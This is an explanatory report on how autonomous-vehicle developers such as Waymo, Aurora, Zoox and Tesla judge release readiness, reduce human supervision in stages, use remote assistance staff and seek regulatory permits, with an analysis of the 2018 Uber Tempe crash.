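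In June 2026 the safety consultancy Edge Case announced the results of a three-month review of Aurora's case. This review went further into the content, because the assessors examined the structure of the whole case and chose for themselves which claims to check against the evidence. They concluded that the case was well structured, broadly in line with industry best practice and actively maintained. Edge Case did not say in the announcement how many claims they sampled or what problems they found.

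Assessors who check only a small sample of claims can easily miss the ones with poor evidence. Suppose a case has 500 claims, ten of which have poor evidence, and the assessors check 50 at random. They have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. If only one claim has poor evidence, they have a 90% chance of missing it. Experienced assessors can improve those odds by choosing the claims that worry them most, but a reader cannot judge how well they chose without seeing which claims they checked.

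Edge Case also has a conflict of interest because Aurora hired it and Aurora's chief executive sits on its board. Edge Case disclosed this and said that he does not select projects or influence reports. The disclosure helps, but an assessor without that connection would have been more convincing. The review took place in 2026, after Aurora had been running driverless trucks for most of a year, so it played no part in the decision to launch.

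Torc, another truck developer, brought in the consultancy Edge Case before its driverless launch. Torc wanted its safety case to align with the AVSC best practices and with the Open Autonomy Safety Case, a framework that Wagner and Carlan wrote at Edge Case (Torc, 2025). In FreightWaves' *Torc partners with EdgeCase to develop comprehensive driverless safety case*, Torc's safety chief said that Edge Case would help with the case. Edge Case would also assess Torc's framework and its criteria for sufficient evidence, and it planned to evaluate the completed evidence later.

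Early help from an assessor probably improves the safety case, because the developer can still change the truck. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) reports using repeated assessments this way with several developers. But an assessor who has advised on a case using their own company's framework is badly placed to notice what that framework leaves out. A developer could use one firm for advice during development and another for the final assessment.

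British guidance defines the assessor's job more strictly. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) has the independent assessor examine the argument and evidence, and then the developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The public accounts of the Waymo and Aurora reviews cover process, structure and evidence, but neither mentions an independent verdict on the risks the company accepted. An assessor could publish such a verdict, along with the number of claims checked and a list of unresolved defeaters, without revealing the developer's software.

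## Deciding whether a release is ready

A safety case is an argument that a company has a sound way of judging its vehicles. The company must still apply that method to each release of its software and hardware to decide whether that release may drive without a human. Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a developer does this. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all of Waymo, describes the company's twelve acceptance criteria, the people who apply them and the limits those people can attach to an approval.

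Waymo repeats its readiness review before it installs a safety-relevant software update, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to *Safe to Deploy*, a summary on the company's blog. Each approval covers one kind of service, in stated places and conditions, up to a stated size of operation.

### The twelve criteria

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Performance or process |
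|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the safety requirements that follow from them | Process |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could exploit known weaknesses, how much harm they could do, and whether staff deal with the serious ones | Process |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and how much risk comes from those that have not | Process |
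| Collision avoidance testing | How the ADS compares with a model of an attentive driver when someone else starts a conflict | Performance |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark | Performance |
| Impeded progress | How often the vehicle stops or slows improperly, or gets stuck until staff retrieve it | Performance |
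| Traffic rules | How reliably the ADS obeys the rules of the road | Performance |
| Vulnerable road users | How the ADS behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Performance |
| High-severity situations | Whether the tests cover foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how the ADS does in them | Both |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every relevant bug, rating each by the worst harm it could plausibly cause | Process |
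| Risk management | Whether staff review each remaining risk above "very low" and resolve it on time | Process |
| Field safety | Whether the company watches its fleet for new risks and acts on them | Process |

Favarò and colleagues name system safety, verification and validation, risk management, and field safety as examples of process criteria. The other labels in the table are based on the wording of each criterion.

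Waymo needs both process and performance criteria. Engineers could complete every planned hazard analysis for a car that drives badly, and a car could do very well in simulation because nobody had analysed the hazards that the simulator leaves out. Either kind of criterion can be quantitative or qualitative. For example, staff can measure a process by the percentage of analyses they have finished, while the performance criterion for vulnerable road users relies on a qualitative review of notable events.

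Some criteria also guard against gaming the others. A developer could reduce its predicted collisions by making the car stop whenever it is unsure. Under the criterion for impeded progress, Waymo would then count the extra stops, paying particular attention to those near fast roads, and estimate how many collisions they might cause.

If a risk remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it, Waymo declares it an "escalated issue". The risk management criterion requires staff to review and approve each escalated issue and to resolve it within a set time, but it allows a release to go out while some are still open.

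The reviewers combine test results for the new release with road data from earlier releases that still behave similarly enough to be relevant. How much they rely on the older data depends partly on how much the software has changed. The statistical methods address the same problem of carrying evidence over, and here too Waymo relies on its staff to judge what counts as similar.

Waymo also examines measures outside the twelve criteria. In one report, it tracks indicators that engineers can calculate often, to check that each update has improved the software. It separately reviews whether its operations and incident teams can support what the release adds, such as freeway driving. Waymo usually introduces new criteria for information only, then adds them to the formal review once staff trust them.

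### Who decides, and when they set the targets

Each method has an owner, a technical expert who runs it and proposes targets for it. When a release comes up for review, the owner writes and presents a report on how the release did. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and is accountable for it. When Waymo described the board in 2020, it consisted of executives from safety, engineering and product.

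The targets pass through the same three tiers before the evaluation begins. For each cycle, Waymo either sets new targets or reconfirms the old ones. It is important to do this before the evaluation for the same reason that a developer must choose the length of a mileage test in advance. If a release gets stuck 12 times per 100,000 miles, executives who have not yet set a target may persuade themselves that 15 would have been fine, but executives who agreed on 10 beforehand have to acknowledge that the release missed the target.

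But the board that approves the release also approves the targets, and every tier is inside the company. An outsider therefore cannot check whether the board relaxed a target between releases.

### Combining the results by judgement

At Waymo, the board combines the twelve results through what Favarò and colleagues call a "qualitative aggregation" rather than a score. They write that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one complete figure. Some criteria may carry more weight than others, for instance because their data are more mature, but there is no formal ranking and no criterion is a fixed pass/fail requirement.

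The board can therefore approve a release that misses a target. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom establishes an unreasonable level of risk, but that a single event can block a release or restrict a service already on the road. They say both have happened at Waymo.

This flexibility can be useful when a release is predicted to have fewer collisions than its predecessor but gets stuck slightly more often than the target allows. A rigid rule would keep the older, more dangerous software on the road. But a board under pressure to launch can find a reason to excuse almost any missed target. Written targets make it harder to do this without others in the company noticing, but they don't prevent it.

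### Four ways to limit the risk of an approval

At Waymo, the board decides both whether to approve a release and how the company may use it. Favarò and colleagues describe four ways the board can limit the risk.

The board can exclude conditions that the ADS handles less well, such as denser fog. It can send the release to part of the fleet first, while staff compare the software's behaviour with the predictions. It can also cap the fleet's total miles and divide them among cities, since the same rule about rain may allow far more wet driving in one city than in another.

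Waymo also limits who may ride at first. When it removed the backup drivers in Denver, its only test city with regular snow and ice, it offered rides only to employees, according to CBS News' *Waymo enters second phase of testing in Denver*.

An invented example shows how the distribution of miles affects risk. A release is predicted to have 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles in one city and 0.6 in a rainier one. If the rainy city gets a quarter of the miles, the average is 0.3, and half of the expected crashes happen there. Cutting the rainy city's share to 5% lowers the average to 0.22. This reduces total harm, but each mile in the rainy city is as dangerous as before.

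### What a mileage cap buys and what it cannot prove

Suppose the board approves this release based on the average prediction of 0.3 serious-injury crashes per million miles, with a cap of 100,000 miles. The expected number of such crashes under the cap is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or about a 3% chance of at least one. The cap is most useful if the actual crash rate is higher than predicted.

| True rate per million miles | Expected crashes in 100,000 miles | Chance of no crash in 100,000 miles | Expected crashes in 5 million miles |
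|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (as predicted) | 0.03 | 97% | 1.5 |
| 3 (ten times worse) | 0.3 | 74% | 15 |
| 30 (a hundred times worse) | 3 | 5% | 150 |

If the release were ten times as dangerous as predicted, the company would probably still reach the cap without seriously injuring anyone. Without a cap, a large fleet could drive 5 million miles within weeks, and the expected number of serious crashes would be 15.

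For the same reason, reaching the cap without a serious crash is very weak evidence that the release is as safe as predicted. A release with ten times the predicted crash rate would still reach it without one about three times in four. At 95% confidence, 100,000 miles without a serious crash rule out only rates above 30 per million miles. To show that the true rate is no higher than 0.3 per million miles, the developer would need 10 million miles without a serious crash, a hundred times the cap.

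Common events are much more informative at this stage. If the developer predicted one improper stop per 1,000 miles, it should see about 100 under the cap. If it sees 200, the prediction was clearly wrong, and the board has good reason to keep the cap until engineers find out why, even if nobody has been hurt.

If all goes well, the board might allow another million miles. By the end of that stage, a release that matched its prediction would have only a 4% chance of two or more serious crashes, while one ten times worse would have an 84% chance. The company would probably have noticed a release that bad by then, after about three serious crashes. That is far better than 15, but the people hurt in those three would have been part of an experiment.

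A cap on miles also does not make each mile safer. This release is predicted to have 0.03 serious-injury crashes over 100,000 miles, while human drivers would be expected to have 0.021 over the same distance, based on Waymo's human benchmark of about 0.21 per million miles across its cities. A low enough cap would make the expected number of crashes negligible for any vehicle, however dangerous, so the board needs to limit the crash rate as well as the miles.

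A cap on total miles also doesn't limit how many cars are on the road at once. Five hundred cars could use up the whole allowance in a day by driving 200 miles each, and a power cut that evening could expose the same fault in all of them. A phased rollout protects against this because most of the fleet would still be running the old release.

### Freeways in 2026

Waymo's freeway service shows how these controls can fall short. Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. After incidents in May 2026, it paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. In the terms of its approval procedure, Waymo excluded freeway driving and then phased it back in.

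On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrections. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued its service on ordinary streets.

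The gradual return probably limited the number of cars exposed to the problem, and excluding freeways let Waymo keep the rest of its service running. But someone at Waymo had judged the corrections good enough to resume, and according to the department they were not. Outsiders can't tell where the judgement went wrong. The simulated closures may have been too unlike real ones, or the board may have known that some cars would still enter closures and accepted the risk, and these explanations call for very different remedies.

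### What Aurora and Zoox publish

Aurora's process broadly resembles Waymo's. Process owners review the safety case, test results, key metrics, risk assessments and operating procedures. The Safety Review Board then decides collectively, based on a "holistic assessment of safety", and can require more work before it signs off. The board also reviews all outstanding risks together, so that it does not accept many small ones without noticing the total. Aurora states that business and legal risks are also part of the release process.

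The main difference is that Aurora must complete its safety case before any driverless operation on public roads, whereas Waymo has no single criterion that must always be met first. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Aurora's board can close a claim by accepting the risk of a failed requirement. Aurora also compares each release with an unpublished "performance bar" that it sets for the particular ODD.

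Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, adds up the risks from different sources, which Waymo considers not yet achievable. According to the company's account, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox estimates the risk from its driving software, its vehicle and its operations, including mistakes by remote staff. It combines these estimates into predicted miles per collision, per injury and per death. Before any safety-relevant change, these figures must meet targets that Zoox derives from human crash data for similar roads.

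Zoox relies more on calculation because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver can't supervise it in the usual way. Test drivers supervise the software in converted cars instead. Qi Hommes of Zoox told Axios (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026) that the company started with a small fleet and checked its predictions against the results. She said that 3 million miles now gave it "quite a high confidence" in those predictions. That confidence may be justified for collisions and minor injuries. But even with no deaths, 3 million miles would rule out only death rates above one per million miles, about 90 times the rate for human drivers in the US in 2013.

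A total risk figure has advantages for people outside the company. Op den Camp and de Gelder, who propose summing risk over scenarios, report that road authorities want an assessment they can understand and explain, and residual risk is a familiar idea. But a total is only as reliable as its least certain part. Engineers may know very accurately how often a brake fails but have only a rough idea of how often remote staff give bad advice, and both estimates go into the same figure. Zoox accepts that the figure cannot adequately cover rare emergencies, and it requires the robotaxi to pass separate tests for those.

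The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers without defining "significantly" or publishing its fleet's current figure. Three weeks before releasing the framework, Zoox had recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene. The recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, records no injuries and no other event of this kind at Zoox. The event shows that a release can meet a numerical threshold and still have a serious gap in what it can perceive, though one such event does not show that Zoox's total was wrong.

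### The objection that Waymo publishes no thresholds

Waymo's account gives no thresholds, which is the most important objection to it. Waymo says it compares the rate of stranded cars with a target, but not what the target is, how often releases miss it or what the board does when they do. Two companies could follow the same procedure exactly and approve vehicles with very different levels of risk. As Axios notes, the United States has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough.

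Favarò and colleagues reply that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, after first working out which measures can be used to combine the remaining risk. They offer the twelve criteria as a first step and refer readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets. One of those papers contains a usable threshold, which is that the car must do at least as well as the model of an attentive driver in the 2022 collision avoidance tests.

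The reply convincingly explains why there is no common standard. If regulators set a maximum rate of stranded cars before anyone had agreed on what counts as stranded, companies could meet it by changing the definition. But the reply doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish the targets it already uses. The Safety Board has to approve numbers before every evaluation, so it can't wait for the industry to agree. Waymo might reasonably worry that readers would compare targets for different cities or treat one company's figure as a universal standard, but it could publish the conditions alongside the numbers.

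The TÜV SÜD audit resolves only part of the objection, because Waymo doesn't mention any thresholds in its announcement. An auditor can confirm that a company set its targets in advance without judging whether they were strict enough.

Waymo could let outsiders test the board's judgement without waiting for a common standard. Before rolling out each major release, it could publish the predicted rates of collisions and stranded cars, then publish the observed rates afterwards. Its staff already compare the two internally. Outsiders might still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but they could see whether the predictions behind the approvals were usually right.

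## Reducing supervision in stages

Once a release is approved, developers usually withdraw their staff in steps before running the car empty, and at each step they rely on the remaining staff to catch the software's mistakes. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented case of that safeguard failing.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's approach from its recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

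| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still, then moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
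| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | The software began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | A bicycle in the car's path | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software discarded an object's past positions every time it reclassified the object. Without those positions, it could not determine that the woman was walking towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

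Uber had limited the braking because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking very abruptly, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. During that second, the car travelled about 19 metres and the software did not alert the operator. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would not have prevented this collision, but it could have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph if the brakes had responded immediately.

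The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Some protection would have been better than none, although the simulations assumed ideal sensors and so probably overstate the system's performance.

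Only the operator was left to prevent the collision. An account on her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. When the radar first detected the woman, the car was 107 metres away with a clear line of sight. At 45 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 59 metres.

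The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for how it ran the tests. The operator had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in autonomous mode. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year.

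The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that nearly always works. Complacency makes supervision least reliable when the software is good but not yet good enough to drive alone. An operator who has to take over every few miles has far more reason to keep watching than one who takes over once a month. The presence of a safety driver therefore doesn't justify switching off other protections. A developer also can't assume that its safety drivers were watching during the miles it counts as supervised unless it has measured where they looked and how quickly they responded.

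### The usual stages

| Stage | What it tests | Who can still prevent a crash | What to know before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The ADS and the driver together | The driver, within a second or two if attentive | How many crashes the takeovers prevented, and how the vehicle copes with faults |
| Onboard monitor | Driving with nobody at the controls | The monitor, if there is a stop button, in about the same time | How often the monitor stopped the vehicle, and whether stopping was safe |
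| Chase car or close remote watching | An empty vehicle with help nearby | Staff outside, by radio, with a delay and a poorer view | Whether the staff prevented any crashes, and what happens if the link fails |
| Empty vehicle | Faults, police stops and recovery with nobody aboard | The ADS and other road users | How often vehicles get stuck, and how soon staff reach them |
| Employees as riders | Boarding, stopping places and help for passengers | The ADS; a rider may be able to request a stop, usually too late to avoid a collision | Whether riders can get out safely and get help |
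| Invited public | Riders who don't know the system | As for employees | Whether riders misunderstand or misuse the vehicle |
| Open service | Busy hours and many vehicles at once | As for employees | Whether staff can cope when many vehicles need help together |
| Harder conditions, such as night, rain, motorways and airports | A wider ODD | Often a safety driver again | Separate evidence for each condition |

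Companies change this order and skip stages, which can be reasonable. A company that trusts its evidence may go straight from a safety driver to an empty car, and one that has already opened a service in another city may need only a few weeks of employee rides.

Moving the safety operator out of the vehicle adds less delay than one might expect. At 45 mph, a car travels 30 metres in the 1.5 seconds an operator inside it might take to react and brake. If the operator is at a desk and the radio link takes a quarter of a second in each direction, the car travels another 10 metres. If an operator looks away for five seconds, as the one in Tempe did, it travels 100 metres. A remote operator is just as likely to get bored, and has only the camera images to go by.

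An onboard monitor with a stop button can prevent the car from driving into something ahead, but can't steer away from a lorry that is changing lanes. Stopping on a motorway may itself cause a crash, so the developer has to examine how each stop affected the traffic behind as well as what it avoided.

A chase car can also distort the evidence because it drives close behind the test vehicle and prevents rear-end collisions, a common type of crash for autonomous vehicles. A good safety record may therefore get worse when the chase car is removed, even if the software does not change.

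The later stages mainly protect passengers. Employees know they are riding in a test vehicle and can describe what went wrong in useful detail. The car poses the same risk to a pedestrian whether it is empty or carrying an engineer or a paying customer. The developer therefore needs to show that the risk to people outside the car is acceptable before it first sends a car out empty.

### Waymo

Waymo began driving near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017 and opened its driverless service there to the public in October 2020. By September 2020, its cars had covered 74,000 driverless miles. Even with no crashes, that distance would rule out only crash rates above about 40 per million miles, ten times the human rate for crashes with any reported injury. Waymo could use the driverless miles to show that the cars coped with riders, faults and recovery, but it had to base its claim about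 crashes on simulation and supervised driving.

Waymo repeated the later stages as it expanded. In San Francisco, it carried employees without a driver from 2022 and let anyone hail a car from June 2024. It started with employees again in Denver. It did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, five years after the first open service.

Waymo's fleet is now much larger. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who help their vehicles remotely. He published the replies in one file, which opens with Aurora's, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo reported in its reply that it had more than 3,000 vehicles in six cities, giving over 400,000 paid trips and driving more than 4 million miles each week. At that rate the fleet covers 74,000 miles in about three hours. A fault that might have gone unnoticed during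 the first driverless stage in Phoenix could therefore appear in several cities within an afternoon.

### Aurora

On 16 May 2025, less than three weeks after Aurora began regular driverless runs, its chief executive announced that an observer who had been riding in the back on some trips would move to the driver's seat (Urmson, 2025, *Updating Our Driverless Operations*). PACCAR, which builds the trucks, had asked for a person in that seat because its vehicle contained certain prototype parts, and Aurora agreed. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck, that the ADS would still do all the driving, and that Aurora's own tests showed the person was unnecessary.

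By then the trucks had driven more than 6,000 driverless miles. This showed that a truck could finish the trip but provided almost no evidence about crash risk, since 6,000 miles without a crash rule out only rates above 500 per million miles. PACCAR wanted someone in the seat because it worried that its own parts might fail, rather than because the software had driven badly. Aurora had concluded that its redundant systems covered those failures.

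An observer in the driver's seat is hard to classify. Aurora assigned this person no driving duties, but someone sitting behind a steering wheel may well grab it in an emergency. To count these trips as driverless, Aurora would have to show that the observer never touched the controls.

In February 2026 Interiano told Markey in a letter that Aurora's remote staff worked day and night shifts to support "24 / 7 driverless operations". He did not mention an observer, so it is unclear whether anyone still rode in the trucks. Aurora announced in April that a carrier had chosen it to scale an autonomous fleet to 500 trucks, and in May that it had launched an autonomous route to Oklahoma City with Volvo. Neither announcement makes this clear, because "autonomous" can describe a truck with a person in the cab.

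### Tesla

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a monitor. In January 2026 it began offering the public rides without one. Press reports described Tesla staff following some of these cars in other vehicles. If those staff could stop the robotaxi, supervision of those rides may only have moved to the car behind. In its reply to Markey two months later, Tesla did not mention chase cars, but wrote that the Austin service had been "fully autonomous" since June 2025, a period that includes seven months with monitors.

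The January change applied to only part of the fleet. In *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, an article in China's *National Business Daily*, 刘 (2026) counted about 20 cars running without a monitor in early June, all in Austin, although Tesla had just extended the service to the whole metropolitan area. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had planned for 500 cars by the end of 2025. In August, Bonk (2026) reported signs that the rest of the Austin fleet had lost its monitors too, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. The service then grew very quickly.

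| Date in 2026 | Tesla's miles without staff aboard, since January | Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | – | 42 |
| Late July | 380,000 | – |
| 3 September | Over 1 million | – |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 970 (on 25 October) |
| 17 November | – | 1,507 |

Tesla supplied the mileages, which are reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) and *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (Tesla Mag, 2026). The last row comes from the state's register, as reported in *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (Teslarati, 2026), which notes that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Waymo had 1,321 vehicles on the same register.

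About two thirds of the 3.1 million miles came in the last six weeks of the period. It is sensible to start with a few cars and learn enough from them to justify adding more. In its first six months without monitors, Tesla's fleet drove 380,000 miles. Even with no injury crashes, that mileage would rule out only rates above about eight per million miles, twice the human benchmark. So Tesla must have relied on other evidence, such as supervised driving and simulation, when it decided to expand.

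Tesla has less experience in some conditions. Tesla Mag reports 862,000 miles at night but only 113,000 in rain. Human drivers would have about 0.4 injury crashes over that distance, so having none in rain would be very weak evidence of safety. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the service also avoids motorways, which airport trips may require. Tesla tests its two-seat Cybercab on motorways with a driver at the wheel.

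The Cybercabs that carry riders have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard could take over. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), Tesla first held a Cybercab event for invited guests on 3 September, opened rides to the public in parts of Austin soon afterwards, and added Dallas on 19 November. The converted Model Y cars had already gone through the earlier stages. Their record is useful evidence about the software, but Tesla needs separate evidence about the Cybercab's brakes, its steering and what its cameras can see.

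TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla's rides in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a safety driver because of California's rules. So in autumn 2026 Tesla was at the first stage in one region and running an open service in others. Whether a company "has removed the driver" depends on the vehicle, the roads and the conditions.

This also makes total mileage hard to interpret. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised driving.

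### Nuro, Lucid and Uber

Uber no longer develops its own driving software. Its planned Bay Area robotaxi service uses electric cars from Lucid and an ADS from Nuro, and the three companies have followed the stages fairly closely.

Lucid delivered the first test cars to Nuro in September 2025, for closed-course testing and supervised driving on public roads. The road tests began in December, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Test rides on public roads followed in April, according to Electrek (2026). The riders were Uber employees, and every car had a safety driver. Electrek reported that Nuro received a permit in May for driverless tests in two counties, by day and night, at up to 45 mph.

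The driverless tests started in late November 2026 in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante en la Bahía* (2026) reports that preparation included runs with nobody aboard on a closed course in Las Vegas, where the cars had to handle crossing pedestrians and vehicles that failed to give way. Uber employees will soon ride without a driver, and the companies plan to admit the public in the first quarter of 2027, slightly later than they had intended. Nuro's chief operating officer said it needed to refine the product and complete the final permits. In Houston, the second planned market, the cars still have a human at the wheel.

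The companies were right to let employees ride while a safety driver was still aboard. They could find problems with pickups and doors without depending on the ADS to drive alone, and they can now remove the driver without introducing passengers at the same time.

The schedule leaves about four months between the first driverless test and the latest date for the public launch. Infobae reports a test fleet of over 100 cars, though Engadget said it was unclear whether all of them would take part at first. If 100 cars drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 1.2 million miles in four months. That is enough to test a claim about injury crashes in general, which requires 0.8 million miles without an injury crash. It is less than a tenth of the distance needed to test a claim about serious injuries. The cars would also have to run the same software throughout, which is unlikely in a test programme.

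### What the remote staff can do

All of these companies have remote staff who can help a vehicle in difficulty. Markey asked how many remote staff there are, where they work, whether they can drive, and how long the signals take. The companies disclosed much more in some of the seven replies than in others.

| Company | Where the remote staff work | Can they move the vehicle themselves? | Signal delay |
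|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 0.10 to 0.14 seconds |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | No | "A few hundred milliseconds" |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Only by prompting a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | 0.15 seconds in the US and 0.25 abroad, one way |
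| Zoox | United States | No | Not given |

At the six companies other than Tesla, the staff mainly answer questions from the cars and suggest or approve a path. Motional's cars usually send questions while stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's cars can send them while driving, and Waymo says the cars resolve most of them before an agent replies.

As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take direct control of a stopped or nearly stopped car to move it out of a bad position. Tesla Mag reports that Tesla's crash figures include collisions in which a remote operator was helping or had taken control. A commentator writing as Motorhead counted five interventions by remote operators in recent federal crash reports and questioned Tesla's claim to Level 4 (Motorhead (2026), *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). That count still needs independent confirmation. Moving a stuck car at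 10 mph is remote driving, and its safety depends on the communications link, but it would not help a car about to hit someone at 40 mph. Waymo's 2 mph tool serves a similar purpose, and the company had never used it outside training.

Only Waymo said how many people were on duty. It had about 70 worldwide, half in the Philippines, for more than 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about every 43. No company disclosed how often its vehicles request help. Waymo and May Mobility called this confidential, and Aurora wrote only that it varies. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for 90% of its requests in 2022 and about 6% now. The drop is encouraging for that type of problem, but total requests could still have gone up.

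The secrecy matters for the later stages because a company planning a larger service has to know both how often its cars request help on an ordinary day and how many would request it at once on a bad one. If 300 of Waymo's cars requested help at the same moment and each request took an agent one minute, then with 70 agents the last car would wait more than four minutes for an answer, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

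Cost pushes companies to employ fewer of these people. The finance chief of Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi operator, told 刘's newspaper that remote and ground staff are among the running costs that make up a large share of the total. One watcher per car would cost about as much as a driver, so no company can build a profitable service that way. Operators therefore have a strong reason to eventually remove supervision altogether, and a reason to economise on the staff who answer the cars' requests.

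### Has supervision gone, or only moved?

Whether remote staff are supervising a vehicle or assisting it depends on what would happen if it lost contact with everyone outside it without warning. If it would be more likely to crash in the next minute, someone outside is supervising it. If it would only take longer to get past a closed road, the remote staff are providing assistance.

Most of these vehicles pass the test, by the companies' own accounts. Interiano writes that if nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find somewhere to stop, and Motional's bring themselves to a safe position. A robotaxi with a chase car fails the test if the people in the chase car are watching for mistakes and can stop the robotaxi.

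Outsiders can't cut the link to test whether a car depends on remote staff, but some facts help, such as who starts the contact. According to Tesla's reply, its staff connect to a car only when the software assigns them a request, so they wouldn't notice a hazard that the car had missed. The number of vehicles per person also helps, because nobody can watch 43 cars closely. An average can mislead, though, since ten of Waymo's 70 agents could in principle be watching ten cars in a new city while the other 60 handled the rest. Tesla could easily have assigned a person to each car when it had 20 without monitors, but it would need several thousand employees to do so with more than a thousand on the road around the clock.

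An independent check would be better than a letter. In 2025 TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote centres as part of an audit, and Waymo reports that the auditors confirmed its staff were assisting the vehicles, not driving them. A company could go further by interrupting the remote link at random on a closed course and publishing how the vehicles responded.

Remote assistance that passes this test can still cause harm. The companies emphasise that the ADS can reject bad advice. This works well if a cyclist is in the suggested path, but less well if an agent says that a closed road is open, because the ADS requested help when it could not determine that itself.

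The same question applies to people inside the vehicle. Urmson said an Aurora truck would be no more likely to crash if its observer fell asleep, but PACCAR, which knew the prototype parts best, was evidently less certain.

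## Obtaining permission from regulators

A company that believes its vehicles no longer need a human supervisor usually still needs permission from a public authority to run them without one. California and China grant permission in stages and require more evidence at each one. Texas and the US federal government rely mainly on the company's own declaration and act later if something goes wrong. European authorities want to approve the system before anyone uses it.

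### Staged permits in California and China

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and commercial deployment. Under rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must obtain them in that order. The rules require at least 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company must also prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

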